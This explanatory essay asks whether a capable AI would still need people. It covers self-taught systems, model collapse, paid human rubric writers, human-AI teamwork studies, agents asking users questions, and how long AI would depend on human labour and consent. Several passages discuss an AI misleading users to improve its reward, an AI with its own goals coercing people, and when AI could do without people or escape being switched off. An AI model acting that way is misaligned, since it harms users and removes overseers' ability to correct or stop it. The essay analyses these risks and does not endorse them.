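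They expect AI agents to learn mainly from experience, meaning data that the agents generate by acting and observing what happens. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about a thousand times as many (100 million) by working with a program that checks proofs.

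Silver and Sutton think human ratings also limit AI. An expert who scores a cake recipe is guessing how the cake will taste, and an AI trained on the scores cannot discover a recipe better than the expert realises. Someone who eats the cake can report the actual result. Silver and Sutton call this signal a grounded reward because it measures the consequences of what the AI did. Exam results could provide a grounded reward for an AI language tutor, and resting heart rate could provide one for an AI fitness coach.

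People would still guide the learning by setting goals and giving feedback. A user might ask an assistant to improve their fitness, and a neural network would turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user was unhappy with the results, the network would change how it combined these measurements. Silver and Sutton describe this as learning on two levels, with the user's feedback at the top and the measurements below. They suggest that a small amount of human data could support a large amount of learning without people.

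This means people are needed to judge whether they are satisfied, but for little else. An AI could also gain by misleading them, as it could with ratings. For example, an assistant rewarded when its user reports less pain might persuade the user not to report it. Silver and Sutton hope that signs of human concern would allow the reward to be corrected before a disaster, such as an AI using all the Earth's resources to make paperclips. They accept that this is not guaranteed, and that people would have fewer chances to step in when agents work alone for long periods.

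They also point out that experience takes time. Even if an AI designs a new drug overnight, the trials will take much longer. A drug trial also needs human patients, but only because the drug is for humans.

### Go and chess

Board games provide the clearest evidence that a system can learn without human examples. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, first learned by imitating moves from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. It also beat AlphaGo Master, a much stronger version that had started from human games, by 89 to 11.

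The researchers also trained a similar network to imitate human players. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day of training.

AlphaZero then applied the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, without the few assumptions specific to Go that AlphaGo Zero had used. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

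People still supplied the learning algorithm, the rules and a definition of winning. The definition was especially important because a computer can apply it to any finished game instantly and without error. AlphaZero could therefore play millions of games without a person judging the results. A later program of Silver's mastered such games without knowing the rules beforehand, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, but it still needed a working game to provide the result.

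AlphaGo Zero showed that human data is unnecessary in Go, but dropping it probably brought only a modest gain. Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin of the investment firm Sequoia, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, say that removing human training raised the system's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to over 5,000. This overstates the effect, because the lower figure belongs to the version that played Lee Sedol. A later version, AlphaGo Master, reached 4,858 while DeepMind was still using human games, which was about three quarters of the improvement from that version to AlphaGo Zero's 5,185.

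### Language models that set their own problems

Outside games, a system needs a supply of problems as well as a way to check its answers. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model writes its own problems about short computer programs. They come in three kinds:

- given a program and an input, predict the output;
- given a program and an output, find an input that produces it;
- given some inputs and outputs, write the program.

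The model proposes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program on that input. The computer rejects programs that contain errors, do something unsafe or give inconsistent results when run again. Otherwise it records the output, which provides a correct answer to check against. The model then tries to solve the problem. It earns a reward for correct solutions and for proposing problems that it can solve only some of the time. Training on these problems raised a small coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests by about ten percentage points.

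The "zero" in the title means that nobody wrote any problems or answers for this stage of training. The model had already learned from a great deal of human text, including code. Without that, it would have been very unlikely to propose a valid program, let alone a useful problem.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also does without the computer's check. One copy of a model sets mathematics problems and another answers each of them several times, with the most common answer treated as correct. This also improved test scores. But as the problems got harder, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, so the model was increasingly training on its own wrong answers.

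### A company that plans to use no human data

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to lead Ineffable Intelligence, a London company he had registered in November 2025. Huang and Lin, whose firm co-led the company's first funding round, say it will build a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, from basic movement to scientific breakthroughs. Unlike the model in *Absolute Zero*, the superlearner would not first be trained on human text. Silver has compared human data to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut, and self-teaching systems to a renewable fuel.

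*Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors had valued the company at $5 billion by September 2026. The company doesn't appear to have published any results. So far, the evidence for its plan comes mostly from games, and the most enthusiastic description of the plan is by people who have invested in it.

Huang and Lin write that the superlearner will learn "in a world built to teach it". Whoever builds that world has to decide what it contains and what to reward, which is a much larger job than writing down the rules of Go. They also suggest that such a system could rediscover language. It might well invent one, but it couldn't learn English from experience in a world without people, because nothing about dogs makes "dog" the right word for them. A superlearner could become excellent at physics and still need human records or contact with people to understand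 what they say.

### Training on a model's own output

Developers could also have a model write ordinary text and train the next model on it. This kind of synthetic data takes little effort to produce, but repeating the process can make models worse, an effect researchers call model collapse.

The rarest cases tend to disappear first. Suppose one example in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and each model learns from 1,000 examples written by the one before. The chance that the first set of examples leaves out the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a model that simply reproduces the frequencies it has seen will never mention the disease, and neither will any later model. If the first set does include the disease, the next set could still leave it out. Real language models can sometimes produce things they haven't seen, but they also lose rare cases.

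In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles. They had it write new articles, trained the next model on those, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a passage about medieval building with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original articles in each round's training data, the models deteriorated much less.

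*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) replies that developers don't normally throw away their old data. The researchers compared replacing the data in each generation with adding the new data to everything already collected. With replacement, language models trained on children's stories got steadily worse. With accumulation, they didn't. (The "real" stories in this experiment had themselves come from OpenAI's models.)

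A simple case shows why accumulation works. Suppose each model only has to estimate an average, and n real examples would give it an expected squared error of E. The model then produces n new examples centred on its own estimate. If each generation uses only the newest examples, it adds another E, so after k generations the error is

k × E

If each generation uses all the examples so far, the new ones make up a shrinking share of the total, and the error is

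E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

With accumulation, the error stays below 1.65 × E no matter how many generations there are. After 100 generations, it is about 1.63 × E, compared with 100 × E with replacement.

But the original examples alone gave an error of E. Accumulation prevented a disaster but did not improve the estimate, because the model's own examples contain no new information about the true average. They can even interfere with learning from real data. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) finds that a small, constant share of synthetic data can stop a model from benefiting from a larger dataset. For example, if 1% of the examples come from a source whose average is wrong by 1, the overall average will be wrong by about 0.01 even with a trillion examples.

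Synthetic data can improve a model if something outside the model checks the data. Suppose 20% of the programs a model writes work, and a test accepts all of those. If the test rejects every faulty program, the next model can learn entirely from working ones. If it accepts 10% of the faulty programs, 71% of the accepted programs work. If it accepts half of the faulty programs, only a third of the accepted programs work. The results of *Absolute Zero*, which used a reliable test, and *R-Zero*, which relied on the model's own answers, fit this pattern.

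Model collapse is therefore a weaker argument for keeping people than it may seem. It shows that an AI needs contact with something other than its own output, but that could be a proof checker or a laboratory. The AI would need human data only to check its model of people.

### What laboratories pay for

AI companies are paying people more than ever to help train models, even as some researchers try to remove people from training. Mercor, founded in 2023, hires lawyers, doctors, engineers and other experts to write tasks for AI models and grade the results. By October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

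Reports about Mercor use several measures of its size. Gross revenue is everything it bills customers over a period, and most of that money goes to its contractors. A run rate, or annualised revenue, is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12.

| Measure | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue | First half of 2026 | $614 million |
| Gross run rate | June 2026 | $2 billion |
| Gross run rate | November 2026 | $3 billion |
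| Payments to contractors | Reported in July 2026 | Over $4 million a day |

The $614 million revenue figure comes from financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. It is 70% more than Mercor's revenue for all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for that year. The latest run rate comes from the chief executive, Brendan Foody, who claimed $250 million of gross sales in a single month, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. Contractors reportedly receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. At that rate, they received roughly $370–430 million of the $614 million.

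About 91% of Mercor's revenue for the first half of the year came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its income is therefore a fairly good sign of what a few leading laboratories want, but it could fall quickly if any of them changed its plans. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026.

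Mercor is also moving into training environments, which are simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise. In July 2026 it announced that it would buy Deeptune, a company that builds replicas of business software. Fortune (2026) described in March how Deeptune's environments imitate the daily work of accountants and customer support staff. Mercor's experts write the tasks and scoring rules, and Deeptune supplies the software in which the agents do the tasks. In February, Mercor had already bought Sepal AI, another maker of training data and environments.

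Foody's explanation of the Deeptune purchase is a lot like Silver and Sutton's argument. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that a model can now learn almost any task that someone can clearly define and score, and that models are now short of places to practise. His company's income suggests that defining and scoring tasks still takes a lot of human work.

### Sorting numbers and advising tenants

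People have to do less of this work when a program can check the result. Such tasks are called verifiable. For example, if a model has to write a program that sorts a list of numbers, another program can confirm that the output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the input. Somebody has to write that check only once, and the model can then practise as many times as needed. The check works just as well if no human understands the sorting method.

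Now suppose the model has to write a letter advising a tenant whether to accept a landlord's offer to settle a dispute. No program can tell directly whether the advice is good. The outcome may take months and depends partly on luck, and nobody will find out what would have happened if the tenant had done the opposite. But a lawyer can write a rubric, or list of grading criteria. It might give three points for noticing a legal deadline and two for comparing the offer with what a court would probably award, and subtract points for promising a win. Another language model can then use the rubric to grade the letters.

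If a lawyer takes five hours at $400 an hour to write a rubric for grading practice letters, the rubric costs $2,000. Spread over 10,000 letters, that is 20 cents each. Paying the lawyer to spend six minutes reading each letter would cost $40 per letter, or $400,000 in total. So even a task that depends on human judgement may need very little human time for each attempt.

But the rubric is only the lawyer's idea of a good letter. A model might learn to list every deadline in the law books to be sure of the three points, and the lawyer would then have to revise the criteria. A model might also find a better strategy that the rubric doesn't reward. Silver and Sutton expect human ratings to have this limit.

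Tasks that are hard to verify can become easier to verify. In a replica of an accounting program, a computer can check whether an agent has recorded an invoice in the right account, so part of an office job becomes verifiable. Legal advice might also become more verifiable if someone followed thousands of tenants and recorded their outcomes. The feedback would then come from those outcomes instead of from experts.

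### Whether the spending shows a lasting need

Foody (2026) claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised human knowledge compounds as models become more capable. He has an obvious interest in saying so, just as Silver has an interest in saying the opposite. But there are good reasons why demand might continue for some time.

Tasks become less useful for training as a model improves. A model learns by comparing attempts that score well with attempts that score badly. If it passes a task half the time, there is a 50% chance that one of two attempts will pass and the other fail. If it passes 99% of the time, the chance is about 2%, so the model has little left to learn from the task. Developers then need harder tasks, which only the better experts can write. This may be part of the reason lawyers now earn $400 an hour for writing them. If a model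 became better than every expert, nobody could write hard enough tasks for it, and demand for this work could end. Developers would then have to rely on tasks that models set for themselves or on results in the real world.

Foody also points out that professional work depends on how a particular company does things, not only on how the job is generally done. A model can't work out a company's refund policy from first principles, and the company may change it next year. AI systems could need this kind of information for as long as companies exist. However, much of it is already in manuals and emails, and an agent working at the company could pick up the rest by being corrected, as a new employee does.

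The need for general professional knowledge looks more temporary, because a laboratory can keep a rubric and reuse it. Foody says the United States has more than 800 occupations. If 1,000 rubrics at $2,000 each were enough for each occupation, the total would be $1.6 billion. At its November run rate, Mercor would pay its contractors that much in about ten months. The real number of rubrics could easily be ten or a hundred times larger, but even spending of billions of dollars a year could be for work that people only have to do once.

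Mercor's own forecasts are mixed. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, says the company expects foundation-model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. They could still be spending more than they do now if Mercor's total revenue roughly tripled. Mercor also expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. Direct costs would fall from 67 to 44 cents per dollar of revenue, so Mercor apparently expects to pay people a smaller share of what it earns, though its total payments would still rise if revenue grew by more than about half.

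Spending figures alone can't show whether the need for human teachers is permanent, since they would look much the same in the early years of a permanent need and in the middle of a temporary one. A better test would be to train two copies of a model, one with rubrics written by experts and the other with rubrics written by an AI, and have other experts compare the results without knowing which was which. If the gap shrank with each generation of models, the need for human teachers would probably be temporary. If it stayed the same, Foody would have a stronger case.

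The value of human data also depends on who is buying it. Laboratories pay lawyers because their customers want advice that is good by human standards. An AI with other goals might have to meet those standards while it depended on customers, but after that it could judge its plans by whether they worked.

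## Whether people add anything to a capable AI's work

Lawyers and doctors help train AI systems by writing rubrics, but people could also help a system after training, by working alongside it or answering its questions. They might contribute skill, such as spotting a mistake in its reasoning, or private information, such as what they want, local facts, or what a colleague said in the corridor. An AI that surpasses every human skill may still lack this private information.

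Suppose an AI has to decide which of two repairs a pump needs. It reasons perfectly from the maintenance records, but on 10% of days a technician has changed something without recording it, and the AI picks the wrong repair. The technician knows about every change but is bad at diagnosis, and alone would be right only 60% of the time. But by telling the AI about the changes, the technician raises its accuracy from 90% to 100%.

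Now suppose the technician hears the AI's recommendation and makes the final decision. The technician corrects the AI whenever there has been an unrecorded change, but wrongly overrules it on a fifth of the other days. The pair is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1), which is worse than the AI alone, even though the technician knows as much as before. A team that does badly may therefore include a person with useful knowledge but use that knowledge poorly.

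### Human skill

Chess is close to a pure test of skill because both players see the whole board, so a human partner has no private facts to offer. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters could also use chess engines. For a while, it seemed that a person and a machine together would always beat either one alone. Engines are now much stronger, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite chess as a case where human help makes the AI worse.

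The broadest evidence from other fields comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, an AI performed alone, and the two performed together. The researchers calculated 370 effects from these experiments and expressed them in standard deviations to compare different tasks.

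On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone where people had been better than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI had been better. Teams also did worse than the better of the two on tasks that required choosing from a fixed set of options. They seemed to do better on tasks such as writing or making images, though that gain was small enough to be due to chance.

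In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing what the AI suggested. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They point to one set of experiments that used equally accurate AI systems for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
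| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

There was room for improvement on the hotel reviews too. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, someone who always knew which to believe would have scored about 88% (1 − 0.45 × 0.27), because at least one of them was right that often. Participants would have scored 73% by accepting every AI suggestion.

These results mostly support the view that people will have little to add. As AI systems overtake people at more tasks, there will be more tasks where teams do worse than the AI alone. But the losses in these experiments don't show that human advice would be worthless to a superintelligence, which could make the final decision itself and ignore any advice it thought was wrong. Also, only three of the experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of a task in advance, which is too few to show whether dividing the work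 helps.

### Doctors and GPT-4

A trial in late 2023 is an example of poor teamwork between doctors and an AI. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in marked the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

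The doctors with GPT-4 could have scored much higher by copying its answers, if they had prompted it well. The researchers had carefully refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone, whereas 16 of the 25 doctors with access to it used such models less than once a month, if at all. Among doctors who used them more often, those with GPT-4 scored about 5 points higher than those without it, but there were too few of these doctors for the figure to be reliable. Some doctors may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial tested none of these explanations.

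Other researchers treated the result as a design problem. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial of GPT-4 with special instructions for working with clinicians. The type of question may also matter. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors made open-ended decisions about managing patient care, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it.

The scores from these trials are a poor guide to how a doctor and a 2026 model would do together, because GPT-4 is now an old model and many doctors have since had much more practice with AI. The trials also leave out much of what a doctor contributes. In the diagnostic trial, clinicians had already summarised each patient's history, examination and test results before GPT-4 saw the case, so its score of 92% depended on their work. Goh and colleagues warn against concluding that the model should diagnose patients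 without a doctor's oversight.

An AI could collect some of this information itself by talking to patients. It would then need doctors less, but it would still need patients to tell it where they feel pain.

### Information that only the user has

Researchers can measure the value of private information more cleanly with software tasks. They can take a task an AI agent can already do, remove part of the instructions, and see whether asking a user makes up for the loss.

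*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents solve more software problems when they question a user about missing details. It used 500 real problem reports, which a language model rewrote to leave out much of the detail. In one version of the test, the agent had only the short report. In another, it had to question a simulated user, a second language model that answered only from the original report. Questions improved success rates by up to 74% compared with the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the models at using the answers, reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report.

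Some of the user's answers gave information the agent could have found by itself, such as which file to change. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the problems when it had asked the user for the file's location and 38% when it hadn't. For Sonnet 4, the figures were 67% and 61%. The models chose when to ask, so the problems in each group may have differed, but a smaller gap for Sonnet 4 makes sense. A more capable agent can search the code itself and needs the user mainly to explain how the program should behave.

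*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) required agents to work out for themselves when to ask for information. The researchers took 300 tasks, half software repairs and half database queries, and removed or obscured three to five important details in each. One task was to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races, but it didn't specify how short a stop had to be. Agents could question a simulated person, who answered only questions about these details.

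The percentages below are for tasks that an agent completed in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Database, all details given | Database, agent may ask | Software, all details given | Software, agent may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

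Agents that couldn't ask questions almost never succeeded. When they could ask, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, and GPT-5.4 asked about 23%. An agent had to fill every gap to pass, so even 61% isn't enough. If an agent has a 60% chance of noticing each of four gaps, it notices all four in only 13% of attempts, and has about a 34% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts.

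The agents also couldn't ask about everything at the start. When Claude could read the database tasks but couldn't look at the databases, it asked about only 11% of the gaps, because it had to begin the work to find out what it didn't know.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They removed the goal from some tasks, background facts from others, and rules against certain actions from others. An agent succeeded only if it finished the task and followed every rule in the original instructions, including any the researchers had removed.

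| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Background facts | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The last row is a little unfair to the agents, since a human contractor would also break rules nobody had mentioned. But it shows why some private information is hard to ask for. An agent that hasn't been given a goal can tell that something is missing, but one that hasn't been told about a rule can finish the job without noticing a problem.

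Huang and colleagues didn't answer the agents' questions, but estimated how much answers would have helped by assuming that every agent that asked would then have done as well as it did with full instructions. On that assumption, the success rate would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the rules were missing.

These experiments show that information can be decisive even when the person who has it contributes no skill, but not how often this happens in ordinary work. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could hardly ever complete without asking, and made sure the agents couldn't look up the answers. An AI with access to a user's emails, calendar and past projects might find or guess many of the same details.

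All three experiments also define success as doing what the user wanted. An AI with its own goals might still want to know about an unrecorded change to a pump it relied on, but it would have no such reason to find out how long a user thinks a quick pit stop takes.

### When an AI should ask

An AI that can consult an expert should do so when

expected loss if the AI decides > expected loss if the expert decides + cost of asking

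The expected loss is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the damage it would do. Asking takes the expert's time and can delay the work.

This rule should be applied to each case, not to averages. Suppose a mistake costs 100 and asking an expert costs 1. The expert is wrong 5% of the time. The AI is wrong only 0.5% of the time in ordinary cases, but one case in twenty depends on a local fact it doesn't have, and in those it is wrong 30% of the time. Its overall error rate is about 2%, so on average it is better than the expert and seems to have no reason to ask.

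The AI's expected loss is 0.5 in an ordinary case and 30 in a case that depends on the local fact. Consulting the expert would bring the total to 6 in either case. If the AI asks only in cases that depend on the local fact, the overall error rate falls from 2% to about 0.7%. If better records later reduced its error rate in those cases from 30% to 4%, it should stop asking.

The AI can sometimes do even better by asking for the missing fact and making the decision itself, as with the technician and the pump.

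The rule works only if the AI can tell which cases it is likely to get wrong, and current agents aren't good at this. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that agents' stated confidence didn't predict their errors consistently better than a simple count of the steps they had taken. Lin and colleagues also argue for focusing on whether stepping in now would change the result, rather than on the agent's chance of failing. Asking doesn't help an agent that would fail whatever anyone told it.

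Agents also often carry on when they have good reason to stop. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave coding agents tasks that they couldn't finish without outside help. In one case, the agent had to edit a file in a folder that only an administrator could change. Nearly all the agents that needed help gathered enough evidence to know it, but 34.0% kept trying until they ran out of steps. That share fell to 6.7% when the researchers added a tool for handing the task to a person and told the agents that not finishing was acceptable. These agents mostly needed permission or access from people, which more intelligence wouldn't have given them by legitimate means.

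Prompts can help models ask questions too, though less reliably. In the *Ambig-SWE* experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of incomplete reports when it was merely allowed to ask, and on 18% when it was told that questions were critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, regardless of its instructions.

*Asking What Matters* (2026), which covers 700 incomplete software tasks, warns that extra questions can waste users' effort without improving the result, since some of the answers will be irrelevant or unusable. When forced to ask questions, Qwen asked six per task, compared with Sonnet 4's four, but learned only slightly more. Sonnet usually explored the code first and asked about what it couldn't find there.

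Much of this poor judgement is probably temporary. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a fairly small model for asking relevant questions about gaps in its instructions. It got better at asking and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between software and databases in both directions. So AI systems might consult people more as they improve, at least for a while, because they would be better at noticing what they didn't know. But they would presumably also get better at finding things out in other ways.

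### Research

Research is one of the hardest tests of whether an AI still needs human colleagues, because nobody can write complete instructions for discovering something new. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives the most detailed figures from inside a laboratory. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using about three working days of agents' time for each day they worked themselves.

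But people still intervened often. OpenAI looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that agents had completed successfully over the previous six months. People had intervened at least once in more than half of them. The company measured this itself, using an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded and excluding those with unclear outcomes.

The figure doesn't show why people intervened. A researcher might have corrected a faulty experiment, mentioned that another team had already tried the idea, or decided to measure something else. Corrections should become less common as agents improve, but researchers could change their minds as often as before, as long as they decide what the research is for. To tell which explanation was right, OpenAI would have to sort the interventions by what people contributed and track each type over time.

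People at OpenAI also still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and agents do very little high-level planning. This could be because the agents plan badly, or because researchers want to keep those decisions. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a system that Fortune (2026) says could set its own research questions with less human input. If it works, it would show that people's help with choosing questions had been useful mostly because they were better at it than the agents, though OpenAI could still want people to choose.

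An independent test suggests that agents were still far from doing open-ended research well in mid-2026. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 to write a paper good enough for a top conference, and gave it six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

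The agents did all the engineering without human help, and the directions they proposed were close to those of the original researchers. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They finished with more than half of the money unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to spend it. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In a run on one of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol with different software failed in nearly all the same ways.

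Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, Kirgis and colleagues consider the rejections unambiguous. Their experiment is also more relevant to a capable AI than the old trials with GPT-4, because it used some of the strongest models available a few months ago.

The agents seem to have lacked skill more than information. AI reviewers had told them about many of the faults that human reviewers later found, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Someone with better judgement might have made them start again with proper data. That makes people useful for now, but a better model could do the same. Nobody could step in during the experiment, so it can't show how much a few hours of human supervision would have helped. A supervisor might have needed the authority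 to overrule the agents as well as good judgement, since the agents had largely failed to act on good criticism.

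## How long an AI would depend on human labour and consent

The agents that wrote those two rejected papers ran on computers that people had built, powered and paid for. An AI could surpass everyone at research and still need people to do this. It would need their labour until machines could do the work, and at least some consent for as long as people could stop it. Either need could end first, since an AI might force people to work without their consent, and people might still be able to switch off an AI that no longer needed their labour.

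### What people do for AI systems now

| Link in the chain | What people do | What would have to replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mine quartz, make wafers, run chip plants and find faults in particular machines | Robots for the physical work, and AI that can work out settings nobody has written down |
| Power | Build and maintain power stations and lines | Robots that can inspect, mend and eventually build them |
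| Repair | Replace worn parts, climb telephone poles, and connect cables in crawl spaces | Durable robots with good hands, and other robots to repair them |
| Transport | Drive, load and unload, and carry parts to machines | Deliveries that need nobody at either end |
| Law and money | Sign leases, obtain permits, employ staff and open accounts | Legal powers for AI systems, or a way to manage without them |

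Chips are probably the hardest of these. In Asterisk's interview with Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production because so much of the knowledge exists only in workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a very capable AI could also learn it by experiment. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will take over chip production later than software or chip design, and with longer delays, because new plants take time to build.

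An AI's access to legal and financial systems depends more on permission than on engineering. An AI agent can advertise a job and send a payment, but JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises it as a person. For now, a person or company has to take legal responsibility for it. Governments could change this without any new technology, and an AI might act sooner if it could find people willing to let it use their names.

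An AI depends on people until it has replaced them in every physical link. If each of the four links has an 80% chance of running without people in ten years, and the chances are independent, the chance that all four will is only 41% (0.8⁴). If one kind of general-purpose robot would solve either all four problems or none, the chance is 80%. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of the work, whereas Lee expects a long list of awkward local jobs, such as one at a mine in Chile that needs someone on site.

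### When AI could maintain itself

Cotra wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably carry on and expand for centuries. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at under 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

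Her estimate assumes that AI improves quickly at both thinking and physical work, and that companies automate as soon as they can, with regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks adding no more than a couple of years. Lee doubts this because of his experience covering robots. Six years before the interview, he had watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere.

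Making chips is a better business than delivering lunches, so companies have more reason to automate it. But Lee questions how much they would gain, because if labour doesn't limit a plant's output, replacing workers saves only their wages. Cotra answers that chipmakers are already struggling to meet demand, and Asterisk's interviewer adds that a shortage of trained workers has made it hard to build plants in the United States.

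There is little evidence from robots. Cotra believes manufacturers are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but accepts that the robots aren't very useful yet. She mostly blames their software. Lee blames their bodies too, because picking something up without crushing it requires a delicate sense of touch. He also thinks a human body is far more durable than any robot that could do the same range of work.

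Suppose an AI needs ten million robots, and factories make 10,000 this year and double their output every year. If the robots never wear out, there will be ten million after ten years. If each lasts only a year, reaching ten million takes 11 years. If each lasts a week, it takes 17, and the factories must then make about 520 million robots a year to keep ten million working. So moderately poor durability would cause little delay as long as output kept doubling. But nobody is likely to pay to keep doubling output if the robots break every week.

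The rate of growth matters more. If output doubles every two years, reaching ten million robots takes over 17 years, even if none wear out. Annual doubling may be possible for a complicated product, since 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says the number of AI chips produced is doubling roughly every year. But customers already want those chips, and few have found much use for humanoid robots.

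Cotra thinks a superintelligence might develop tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological, that could replace human labour before anyone had built enough robots to do so. Lee finds it plausible that developing such machines would take decades, even with a great deal of intelligence.

### Being able to manage without people

An AI could be able to survive without people and still lose a great deal by getting rid of them. In a later article for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates three thresholds for any industry:

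- adequacy, when machines can just about keep some output going without people;
- parity, when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people;
- supremacy, when removing the people would increase output.

She thinks AI research is close to adequacy, but that the production of chips, power and everything else AI needs is further from it. In every major industry today, output would fall to zero if people stopped working.

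If removing people would cut output by 60%, an AI that could survive without them would still have a strong reason to keep them at work. That reason disappears only at supremacy, when people produce less than it takes to feed and supervise them. Lee expects a long period in which machines do 95–99% of a job and people do the rest, because specialised robots with a human helper are cheaper than humanoids. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to shorten that period.

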